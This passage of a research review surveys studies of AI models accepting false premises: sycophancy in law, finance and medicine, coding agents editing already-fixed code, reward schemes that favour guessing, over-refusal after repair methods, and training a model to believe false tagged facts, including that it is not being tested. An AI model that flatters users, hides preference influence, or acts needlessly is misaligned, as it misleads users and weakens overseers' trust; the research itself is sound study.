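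Molfetta and colleagues conclude that law is especially vulnerable and that larger models defer more, but the support for both conclusions is weaker than their wording suggests. When given altered material, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law. The two GPT-OSS models showed the largest gap in the other direction, doing worse in law.

The effect of size comes mainly from comparing different families. The larger Qwen model did slightly better with altered law than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models were almost level, although one is about six times the size of the other. The researchers also use a "citation sycophancy index", in which a lower score means more deference. With G for accuracy with true documents and C for accuracy with altered ones, it is

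1 − (G − C) / (1 − C) = (1 − G) / (1 − C)

The index is therefore the error rate with true documents divided by the error rate with altered ones. It is 11.6/86.3, or 13.4%, for GPT-OSS 20B and 7.5/86.6, or 8.7%, for GPT-OSS 120B. Almost all of the difference comes from the larger model making fewer mistakes with true documents. The index is a poor guide to a model's credulity because reading accurate law correctly more often lowers the score, which makes the model seem more deferential.

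It's also unclear how much doubt was reasonable. The researchers designed the legal questions so that nobody could answer them without the source documents, so even a careful lawyer who had only an altered copy of a regulation might be misled. The results show that a model with access to legal documents is only as reliable as those documents. The same would be true of a specialized model unless it had learned the true text in training.

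*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests another 13 models on Korean court work, and none had special legal training either. In one part, some instructions nudged the models toward a particular position, and the average F1 was 0.645. That score combines answers to neutral and leading instructions, so a model that knows little Korean law would do badly even if the nudges had no effect. In another part, the models judged statements containing invented citations or facts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.933, so the best general models can often recognize false law when asked to check it.

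### A finance model and the wrong annual report

The best result for a specialized model outside medicine is for Palmyra-Fin, a finance model, and it comes from Writer, the business software company that makes and sells the model. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Writer researchers Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested it and 23 other models on FailSafeQA, a benchmark of 220 questions and requests about the annual reports that American companies file with regulators. In some conditions the researchers attached an unrelated report or none at all. A user who asks what reason "the report" gives for higher revenue is then wrongly assuming that the right report is attached, and a good reply would point out that it is missing.

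Palmyra-Fin responded acceptably to 95% of the questions that came with an irrelevant report and 66% of those that came with no report. Its average of 80% was the highest of the 24 models. Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, averaged 79%, and GPT-4o averaged 47%.

FailSafeQA also shows whether a model declines too often, which few of these tests do. When the right report was attached and the question was clear, 96% of Palmyra-Fin's answers were acceptable, so it wrongly declined at most 4% of the time. If each proper refusal counts as a challenge, its challenge rate minus its false-alarm rate is at least 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is at least 0.79 − 0.05 = 0.74. With 220 questions in each condition, the overall difference between the two models is too small to mean much.

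Palmyra-Fin was less cautious when asked to write something than when asked a question. It responded acceptably to 83% of the questions that lacked the right report, but to 65% of requests for a text such as a blog post. Other models had the same weakness, often to a greater degree. GPT-4o, for example, scored 50% and 25%. This fits the earlier evidence that a routine task can keep a model from raising objections it would otherwise make.

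The result counts against the idea that specialized models generally accept whatever they are given. It doesn't show that finance training made Palmyra-Fin more careful, because Kamble and colleagues did not test the model Palmyra-Fin was built from, which might have done just as well. Writer might also have trained Palmyra-Fin to handle missing files, since business customers would find that useful. Writer's interest in the outcome is another reason for caution, although a company that only wanted to win could have chosen a benchmark where its model did not tie with a free one. The judge was a Qwen model, so any bias it had may have favored other Qwen models.

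### Analysts who dispute the answer

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Writer, tested eight general models on two sets of financial tasks but did not include the company's finance model. In FinanceBench, the model gets the relevant company filings and must extract figures or calculate with them. In Finance Agent, it must first find the documents using software tools.

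The researchers misled the models in three ways. In a rebuttal, the user rejected the model's first answer, whether or not it was right, and asked it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In the third condition, the prompt described user beliefs or preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on FinanceBench.

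| Model | Original accuracy | After rebuttal | After contradiction | With conflicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 improved after a rebuttal, presumably because it could fix mistakes on a second attempt. Zhao and colleagues describe the losses from rebuttals and contradictions as low to modest, which fits most of the FinanceBench results. But on Finance Agent, a contradiction cut Kimi's accuracy from 50% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 62% to 36%. Sonnet's FinanceBench results are less certain because the paper's tables give conflicting figures.

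The stated preferences did much more damage, but following them was not always a mistake. In one example, the correct answer used a standard formula for how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers, but the user's profile said their team uses a simpler one. An assistant that used the team's formula and mentioned the difference would be responding appropriately. In another, a senior analyst insisted on a lower growth rate and had complained about AI assistants that calculated one above 18%, so giving in would be sycophantic.

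Whether the models disclose the influence of a user's preferences therefore matters as much as their accuracy. When GPT-5.2 got a FinanceBench answer wrong in the preference condition, it failed to acknowledge that influence 76% of the time. The preferences substantially reduced accuracy only when they conflicted with the answer. When GPT-5.2 was given irrelevant details about the user, such as a liking for brief replies, its accuracy was 83%.

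The study includes one small experiment with finance training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B, a general model, on 1,000 finance examples, half of them with misleading preferences added, hoping it would learn to ignore such preferences. Conflicting preferences in the prompt reduced its FinanceBench accuracy from 79% to 36% before training and from 78% to 38% after. The trained model acknowledged the influence of the preferences in somewhat more of its errors than it had before training.

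This experiment can't show how ordinary finance training affects a model's skepticism, because the researchers did not train another copy on the clean examples alone. The finance training might have made the model slightly more compliant while the misleading examples made it slightly less so. But the experiment suggests that a short course of finance training, even one designed to increase skepticism, has little effect on it.

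### Programming problems with planted faults

In code, the closest comparison involves two specialized models from the same family. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, built the FPBench benchmark from 600 standard programming problems. They introduced faults into each problem in three ways, making 1,800 faulty versions, and gave these to 15 models. They counted how often each model reported the fault on its own and how often when told to check the premises.

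Only one of the three kinds of fault, a misleading comment or hint that contradicts what the program should do, is strictly a false premise. The other two remove information, such as a variable name, a constant or an important condition. As the example with the missing price showed, models may notice missing information more readily than wrong information.

The table compares Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba specialized for programming, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which it trained to work with images as well as text.

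| Type of fault | Coder, unprompted | VL, unprompted | Coder, told to check | VL, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 30% | 32% | 56% | 49% |
| Misleading comment or hint | 25% | 25% | 41% | 37% |
| Important condition removed | 31% | 41% | 56% | 56% |
| Random piece of information removed | 34% | 29% | 66% | 54% |

Without prompting, the two models were about equally likely to report a fault, and their rates were identical for misleading comments. When told to check, the coding model found more faults than the image model. One interpretation uses the product from earlier, the chance that a model notices an error times the chance that it then mentions it. If telling a model to check reveals every fault it can notice, then the coding model noticed 56% of the faults and mentioned 54% of those without prompting (0.30/0.56). The image model noticed 49% and mentioned 65% of those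 (0.32/0.49). On this interpretation, training on code might have made the model better at finding faults but less likely to mention them.

That interpretation needs false-alarm rates, which Li and colleagues don't report. They also gave the models the original, undamaged problems, but used them only to compare the length of the answers. The instruction might have made the coding model object to sound problems too, as Wagner's blanket instruction did with two other models. It may also make a model look for faults it would otherwise have missed, in which case the 54% and 65% don't measure how readily it reports faults it has already noticed.

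The models are only roughly matched, since they share a size and generation but neither is the base of the other. Qwen2.5-VL, the image model, also had further training, and Li and colleagues describe it as specialized in mathematical reasoning. A difference between the two could come from the coding model's training, the image model's training or both. The general assistant Qwen2.5-32B would be a much better comparison. Li and colleagues list it among the models they tested, but their tables have no results for it.

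General models varied far more than these two. GPT-4.1 reported 23% of the faults unprompted and 81% when told to check, while DeepSeek-R1 reported 57% and 77%. As with sycophancy in medicine, a survey's result would depend on which general models it included.

The scoring also gives no credit to a model that avoids an error without reporting it. If a comment wrongly describes a loop as adding up even numbers, a model could ignore the comment and write correct code, but the benchmark would still record a failure to report the fault. When information is missing, a model may make a reasonable choice and continue. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) examined 180 programs that models had written from ambiguous instructions and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions per program. Some are harmless, but others, such as choosing a weak method of storing passwords, are not. Wu also cites research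 in which coding models usually wrote code instead of asking about unclear requirements.

### Bug reports without a bug

A coding agent is a language model that can read, run and edit the files of a software project. Developers often ask agents to fix a reported bug. If someone has already fixed the bug, the report contains a false premise, and the agent should leave the code unchanged.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested whether agents built on four models would edit code that was already correct. Each agent received the original bug report after the correct fix had been applied. Across 50 runs per model, the agents edited the code anyway in 60% to 90% of cases, with GPT-5 at the lowest rate.

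Unlike the models in most other tests, agents can run the program and see whether the bug occurs, so their errors are harder to blame on missing knowledge. But the test counts an empty patch as a success whether or not the agent tells the developer that the bug is gone, so a success does not prove that the agent challenged the premise.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, FixedBench, with 200 tasks that need no code changes. They ran five models in four agent systems and concluded that language models have an "action bias", a tendency to act even when they should do nothing. Neither study compared agents before and after training on code, so the bias may have little to do with specialization.

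Training on coding tasks could plausibly make models less skeptical of false premises. Tests of coding agents usually measure how many real bugs they fix, so an agent gets no credit for recognizing that a report is out of date. If developers train agents on similar tasks, the agents could learn to expect a bug every time, much as a medical model might learn to trust exam questions. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same bug reports, adding reports of already fixed bugs for one copy, and checking whether that copy leaves more sound code alone without missing more real bugs.

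Gloaguen and colleagues found that telling coding agents to reproduce the bug before changing anything reduced unnecessary edits. But when an earlier fix had solved only part of the problem, agents with this instruction tended to leave the code alone even though it still needed a patch.

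## Supervised fine-tuning experiments and what remains inside the model

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained general assistants on ordinary question-and-answer data and found that the assistants became worse at declining questions with no answer. Training on general trivia was enough to do this. The models' internal activations still differed between sound and faulty questions, which suggests they had kept some of the relevant knowledge but used it less. In a later experiment, training on deliberately false documents had a more drastic effect and seems to have removed the internal sign of falsity as well.

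### Training on questions that all have answers

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. HotpotQA and Natural Questions cover general knowledge, MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams, and BioASQ covers biomedical research. They then gave the models five honesty tests that aren't limited to any field. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, and NEC contains questions about concepts that don't exist. RefuNQ adapts ordinary search questions so that the right response is a refusal. KUQ and SelfAware include questions whose answers nobody knows.

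Each test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers report F1 and the refusal gap, which is the share of unanswerable questions a model refuses minus the share of answerable questions it refuses. The table gives both scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning, with F1 as a percentage and the gap in percentage points.

| Honesty test | F1 after HotpotQA | Gap after HotpotQA | F1 after MedMCQA | Gap after MedMCQA |
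|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 | 23.3 | 58.5 | 28.6 |
| NEC | 35.5 | 13.8 | 45.1 | 20.6 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 | 17.1 | 52.4 | 29.6 |
| KUQ | 68.5 | 50.1 | 67.5 | 48.1 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 | 51.1 | 62.7 | 45.9 |

A graph in the paper shows honesty falling substantially as Llama trains on HotpotQA, so fine-tuning can reduce honesty even on questions unlike those in the training data. But the main results omit scores for the original Llama, so they don't show how much the medical training reduced honesty.

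The HotpotQA and MedMCQA versions started from the same model, so the one with the lower score ended up further below it. Averaged over the five tests, the HotpotQA version had an F1 of 52.0 and a gap of 31.1 points, while the MedMCQA version had an F1 of 57.2 and a gap of 34.6 points. Training on general questions therefore lowered F1 at least as much as training on medical ones. One would expect this if further training on straight answers weakens habits from the assistant training, whatever the subject.

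The medical training also didn't produce a good medical model. The fine-tuned Llama got only 10.3% of MedMCQA's own test questions right, while random guessing among four options would get about 25%. The scoring may have required more than choosing a letter, but a model that scores this low is a poor stand-in for MedGemma.

Shi and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that fine-tuning harms honesty in specialist fields: one about educational content, the test of false legal premises by Dahl's team, and the medical hallucination survey by Kim, Jeong and colleagues. The last two do not support that claim, because Dahl's team tested only general models and the medical survey did not vary the fine-tuning.

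### Signs that the knowledge survives

Shi and colleagues concluded from two further experiments that fine-tuning had damaged the model's expression of honesty but not its awareness of what it knows. Both experiments used Llama after training on HotpotQA, which is not a specialist dataset.

In the first, they trained the model on examples that admit ignorance when a question is beyond its knowledge. Its honesty recovered substantially after only 60 parameter updates. If fine-tuning had destroyed the underlying ability, rebuilding it would presumably have taken longer.

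But 60 updates might also be enough to teach a model to refuse more questions of every kind. In the main results, this refusal training raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5 to 68.6, but the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. The model refused more often but slightly less selectively.

The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to tell FalseQA's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model did well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining, so fine-tuning had neither erased the distinction nor changed how the activations represent it. The results were similar whether fine-tuning updated all the model's parameters or only a small set of added ones.

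A probe shows what information a researcher can read from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Probes can also respond to something other than what they were designed to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that probes separated honest from dishonest conditions much better after five models were fine-tuned on wrong answers. The paper warns that this improvement doesn't prove the models represented honesty more strongly, because the probes might have detected traces of the fine-tuning itself.

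*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar split between what a model represents and what it does. After fine-tuning on harmless datasets of general or coding instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests. A probe that was not retrained still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

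The study also found that, at the end of the request, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were still as far apart as in the original model. At the last marker before the reply, only 27% to 34% of that separation remained. The model apparently still represented the harm while reading the request, but much less of that information reached the point where it began to answer.

Training on medical exam questions had almost no such effect. After training on MedQA, the model complied with 1.4% of harmful requests and kept 89% of the separation at the last marker. After training on grade-school math problems, it complied with 0.3%. Training on varied instructions may therefore weaken refusals more than training on exam questions. This doesn't show that a model trained on exam questions will still challenge false premises, because refusing a harmful request is different from correcting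 a mistake.

### Repairing selected neurons

If the knowledge survives fine-tuning, restoring the parts of the network that express it might be enough to repair the model. Shi and colleagues' method begins by measuring how much each neuron, meaning one row of weights in a layer, matters to honesty and to the new task. Using 128 examples of each kind, it calculates how sharply the model's error changes when the neuron's weights change, squares the result and averages it. If these averages are s(honesty) and s(task), the neuron's priority is

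priority = s(honesty) × log(s(honesty) / s(task))

For example, a neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of 4 × log 4, or about 5.5 with natural logarithms. If it also scored 4 for the task, the logarithm, and therefore the priority, would be 0. The method thus gives higher priority to neurons that matter a lot to honesty and little to the task. The top half in each layer become candidates for repair.

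The method then measures how much fine-tuning changed these candidates in each layer, dividing the change in their weights by the weights' original size. In the 40% of layers with the largest relative change, it restores the candidates' weights to their values from before fine-tuning. Since the candidates are half of the neurons in each layer, this restores 20% of all neurons.

These restored neurons share the layer with neurons that still have their fine-tuned values, so the layer's output won't match the original model's. The last step therefore adjusts the restored weights to bring the layer's output on the honesty examples as close as possible to the original. The procedure takes about four minutes and involves no further training.

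The researchers compared it with five alternatives. The simplest puts examples of appropriate uncertainty in the prompt. Refusal training fine-tunes the damaged model on examples of saying "I don't know". Rehearsal mixes such examples into the original fine-tuning data. The other two, DPO and ORPO, are forms of preference tuning.

The table shows the results after MedMCQA training. The last two columns are calculated from the published F1 and gap on FalseQA, assuming that half of its questions have false premises. With F1 and the gap g as fractions, the share of false-premise questions refused is

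r = F1 × (1 − g) / (2 × (1 − F1))

and the share of sound questions refused is r − g.

| Method | Average F1, five tests | Average gap, five tests | Gap on FalseQA | False-premise questions refused | Sound questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 57.2 | 34.6 | 28.6 | 50% | 22% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.1 | 29.9 | 14.5 | 20% | 6% |
| Refusal training | 67.0 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 88% | 66% |
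| Rehearsal | 64.2 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 99% | 96% |
| DPO | 67.6 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 80% | 55% |
| ORPO | 70.1 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 67% | 39% |
| Neuron repair | 73.0 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 84% | 59% |

F1 can be misleading. The model repaired with rehearsal has an F1 of 67.3 on FalseQA, well above the unrepaired model's 58.5, but it refuses nearly every question, whether or not its premise is false.

The neuron repair has the best averages, and it keeps the model's accuracy on MedMCQA at about 10%. But it doesn't help the model distinguish false-premise questions from sound ones. On FalseQA, it raises refusals of false-premise questions from about 50% to 84%, but it also raises refusals of sound questions from about 22% to 59%, so the gap between the two rates narrows slightly. None of the six methods widens that gap after the medical training. After the HotpotQA training, the repair narrows it from 23.3 to 17.6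 points.

The improvement in the average gap came from the other four tests. On one of them, which asks about invented concepts, the repair widened the gap from 20.6 to 39.7 points. The repair seems to help a model report that a concept is unfamiliar, which is different from detecting a false premise in a question about a familiar drug.

The method still achieved half its gain when the researchers picked neurons at random and kept the final adjustment, raising the average gap after medical training from 34.6 to 40.4 points. Some neurons may matter more to honesty than others, but much of the benefit comes from moving part of the network back toward the original model.

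Shi and colleagues say the repair recovered 33.25% of the compromised honesty. This is close to the average relative rise in F1 after the two kinds of training, about 34%, so the figure probably reflects that rise rather than the reversal of a third of a measured loss.

### When training removes the sign of falsity

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model to treat whatever appeared in a special tag as true. They wanted to help safety researchers, who sometimes need a model to believe something false, such as that it isn't being tested. They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on about 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. Other models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles and textbook passages, presenting false facts as true. Each document followed a tag stating its fact. The training data also included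 some documents about true facts, and ordinary instructions with the original model's answers.

They then put false facts that the model had not seen in training in the tag. In one case, the tag stated that Bill Gates had founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, and it answered 28 years. For 9% of simple questions about new facts, the original model acted on the false fact without mentioning the tag. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

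To check whether the model still registered these facts as false, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce. They counted how many of the ten strongest words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count, measured just after the facts or statements in the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Original model | After training |
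|---|---|---|
| False fact in the tag | 0.534 | 0.013 |
| True fact in the tag | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| False statements from another dataset, in the tag | 1.46 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| The same false statements, without the tag | 1.74 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

After training, the lens detected no more sign of falsity in a false fact than in a true one. The researchers refitted the lens to each trained model in case the original lens no longer read the activations properly, and they got the same result. Even without the tag, the signal for false statements fell by about four-fifths, so training had made the model less responsive to falsehoods in general.

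The model also became harder to correct. When told twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact, the trained model maintained it through both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. However, the facts with the weakest signals of falsity were not the ones the trained model held on to most, so the lens is only a rough guide to how firmly it believed each one.

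Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per fact. They then asked the models whether various things were real, including an invented river and an invented mineral called orrenite. The models still recognized real things, but training on one confident falsehood made them more likely to accept other invented things. The average probability of "real" for invented things rose from 0.8% in the original model to 34.3%. In medicine, the same effect might make a model more likely to accept a disease like Vorliera syndrome, which the patient suggested in the MedGemma study. Scores on three standard tests of ability barely changed, so a developer checking only those would have missed the problem.

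These results don't directly contradict those of Shi and colleagues, because the two methods measure different things. A probe can detect a distinction in the activations that doesn't affect the model's words, while the lens identifies words the model is close to producing. A probe might still have distinguished true facts from false ones in Sutradhar and Roger's model.

The training was also very different. Exam answers are mostly correct, so they rarely conflict with what a model has already learned. Training on them puts little pressure on the model to stop representing falsehoods as false, though it may make the model less likely to point them out. Sutradhar and Roger's model was trained to predict hundreds of thousands of documents that treated false claims as true, and representing those claims as false would have made its predictions worse.

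A specialized model could lose this ability in a similar way if its developer continued pretraining it on a large amount of text with many false or outdated claims. The risk would probably be greatest if those claims always followed a recognizable label, such as a guideline heading, which could act like the tag. Accurate guidelines would be less likely to have this effect, but neither study tested them.

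Model size may matter too. When the researchers repeated the training with a 27-billion-parameter model, it acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time but usually mentioned the prompt as its source. It acted on them without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. The larger model seems to have mostly learned to follow the tag as an instruction, without adopting the facts as its own.

### How a habit spreads to other fields

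If specialized training teaches a model to go along with mistakes in medicine, the model may also go along with mistakes in other fields. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on deliberately bad advice to test how bad habits spread. One set of examples came close to direct training in accepting false premises, because the assistant agreed with whatever the user believed. In one example, a user said that people with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor, and the assistant confirmed it.

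The researchers varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, then measured how often each model was sycophantic in its training field and in other fields. They converted each rate into its position z on a standard bell curve, where a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of fields, the results then fell close to a straight line:

z(other field) ≈ α + β × z(training field)

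Sycophancy rates were about equal in the two fields, so a model that had learned to agree with 70% of users' mistaken beliefs about law would also agree with roughly 70% of those about finance or sports. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines to four models and used them to predict the behavior of the fifth, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Training on medical advice gave similar results.

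Unsafe advice spread less completely. The slope β measures how fast unsafe advice increases in the other field as it increases in the training field. When researchers trained only a model's first three layers on bad medical advice, the slope for home repair advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For example, if unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84% and unsafe repair advice started at 30%, unsafe repair advice would rise to 54% with the steeper slope and 44% with the shallower one.

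The choice of which layers to train made little difference to how far sycophancy spread to other fields. In comparisons matched on the sycophancy rate in the training field, training the last layers gave lower rates in other fields 63% of the time, but the median difference was about 2 percentage points.

These experiments show how far a habit can spread once a model has learned it, but not that ordinary medical data teaches the habit. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared models trained on bad medical advice with others trained on good medical advice. By their main measure, the bad-advice models gave unsafe answers about home repairs 34 to 96 percentage points more often. By a stricter measure, the difference was at most 10 points. So by the main measure, at least, the quality of the medical answers clearly mattered, and the subject alone can't explain the result.

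Developers also have a reason to test a medical model outside medicine, because sycophancy can spread from one subject to another. A model trained on many replies that flatter patients might also correct people less often about legal or financial matters.

### Training a model to sound warm

Fine-tuning can make a model more credulous without adding any false information. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the factual content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

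The warm models made more mistakes on four sets of questions, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA and 7.4 points on average. (The paper's summary gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points.) The increase grew to about 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, and to 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion. Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion. A warm model might therefore fail to correct a worried daughter who is sure that amoxicillin will help.

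Ibrahim and colleagues used several controls to find out why the warm models made more errors. The models had mostly kept their general abilities, scoring about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Shorter answers didn't explain the errors either, since the average increase was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

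In the most useful control, the researchers ran a second round of fine-tuning for three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Since the cold models had trained on the same number of conversations as the warm ones, further training alone can't explain why the warm models became less accurate. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but the warm style is the most likely cause. Asking the original models to be warm in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

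The results for the cold models also seem to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that ordinary question-and-answer training makes models less honest. The training examples may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues included conversations in which the assistant had refused a request, so that fine-tuning wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing. HotpotQA trains models only to answer. This comparison is indirect because the two teams used different tests, but it suggests that the behavior shown in the training examples matters more than additional training itself.

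Developers of medical assistants may well want a warm style as well as medical expertise. If they train a model on sympathetic conversations with patients, any loss of skepticism could come from the sympathetic style rather than the medical content. Comparing the model with its base model wouldn't distinguish these causes. Developers would also need to train a second version on the same medical content in a neutral style.

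In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) examined whether some of the harm from warmth training comes from how researchers build the training data. They report that warmth training also makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such effect on a standard set of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be more disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation. Models trained on these conversations were harder to manipulate, which suggests that a model can learn a warm manner without learning to go along with the user.

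## Reinforcement learning and the reward for always answering

Reinforcement learning favors high-scoring answers, so a model can learn to stop admitting doubt if the scoring rule gives no credit for it. In one study of mathematics, four models refused at most 8% of unanswerable problems after ordinary reinforcement learning. Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised the refusal rate to at least 73% for three of the four. However, models challenge somewhat more false premises when they reason before answering, but they still accept many.

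### When guessing always pays

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a guess pays even when p is 1%. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only when

p > k/(1 + k)

The model should then answer only if it is more than 50% sure when k = 1, or more than 75% sure when k = 3. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests k = 1 for homework help and k = 100 for medical diagnosis. At k = 100, the model would have to be 99% sure, so it would seldom name a diagnosis if it followed the rule exactly.

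GRPO, a common training method, applies such scores by sampling several answers to the same question and making those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model gives eight replies, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, the average score is 0.25, so the abstention, which scores 0, becomes less likely, as do the wrong answers. With k = 1, the average is −0.375, so the abstention becomes more likely.

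A penalty of this kind teaches a model to be cautious about its answers, but Wagner's results suggest that it may not teach the model to be skeptical of the question. If a model assigns a 95% probability to seven days being the expected answer to the flu question, it should give that answer under any penalty below 19 points. A model probably needs faulty questions in its training to learn to object to them.

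### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested both kinds of training. They took about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an unrealistic condition, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question.

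In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single answer, because the integers could also run from 27 to 44, which would make the erased number 37. Given this version, a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37, while one trained on unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know.

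Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and judged about 87% successful, so some of the "unanswerable" training problems probably had answers. The team tested on 246 problems that people had verified, a collection of unanswerable word problems called UMWP, and unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware.

The reward was 1 for a right answer to a sound problem or for "I don't know" in response to a faulty one, and 0 for anything else. If u is the chance that a problem is faulty and p is the model's chance of solving it if it is sound, refusing pays when

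u > p/(1 + p)

A model that would solve 60% of sound problems should refuse when its estimated chance of a fault is above 37.5%. If training includes no faulty problems, the chance of a fault is always 0 and refusing never earns a reward.

Before training, the four models refused between 0% and 20% of the unanswerable questions on average. The tax was large relative to these low starting rates, with some refusal rates falling by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the UMWP problems fell from 30% to 8%. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the result after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second is the result when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. The last column averages the scores on five tests of answerable mathematics.

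| Model | Refused, verified problems | Refused, UMWP | Refused, SelfAware | Accuracy on answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

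The smallest model started refusing most unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of its training data. At 50%, accuracy on answerable problems fell by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Llama. The two instruction-trained models learned to refuse quickly, often within 50 training steps. This fits the earlier evidence that brief training can restore a model's tendency to answer "I don't know."

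Shi, Zhao and Song take the SelfAware results as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the SelfAware questions in their test were unanswerable, so a model that had started refusing all factual questions would have scored just as well. The mathematics scores show that the models did not refuse answerable mathematics problems en masse, but there is no similar check for factual questions.

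### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two of the reasoning models could be compared with the models they were built from, and their rate of abstention on questions that called for it was 24 percentage points lower on average. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can examine the effect of reinforcement learning separately.

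| Comparison | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to s1.1 | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 8B, reinforcement learning stage | 53% | 51% | 74% | 75% |
| Tülu 3 70B, reinforcement learning stage | 67% | 66% | 79% | 79% |

The large drops in the first two rows don't come directly from reinforcement learning, because R1-Distill and s1.1 both learned by imitating written reasoning. R1-Distill's examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. In Tülu, the reinforcement learning stage lowered scores by only one or two points. It also barely improved accuracy, so it may have been too light to do much harm. Tülu's sharpest loss on questions with missing details came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

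The two reasoning models also abstained less in mathematics and science, the fields they had trained on most. In one question, the researchers removed the description of a ladder but still asked how fast its top was sliding down a wall. In its reasoning, s1.1 noted that the ladder's length was missing, tried several lengths that might lead to one of the listed answers, and chose 6√2 meters per second. Allowing s1.1 more reasoning made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining, and on UMWP it abstained less.

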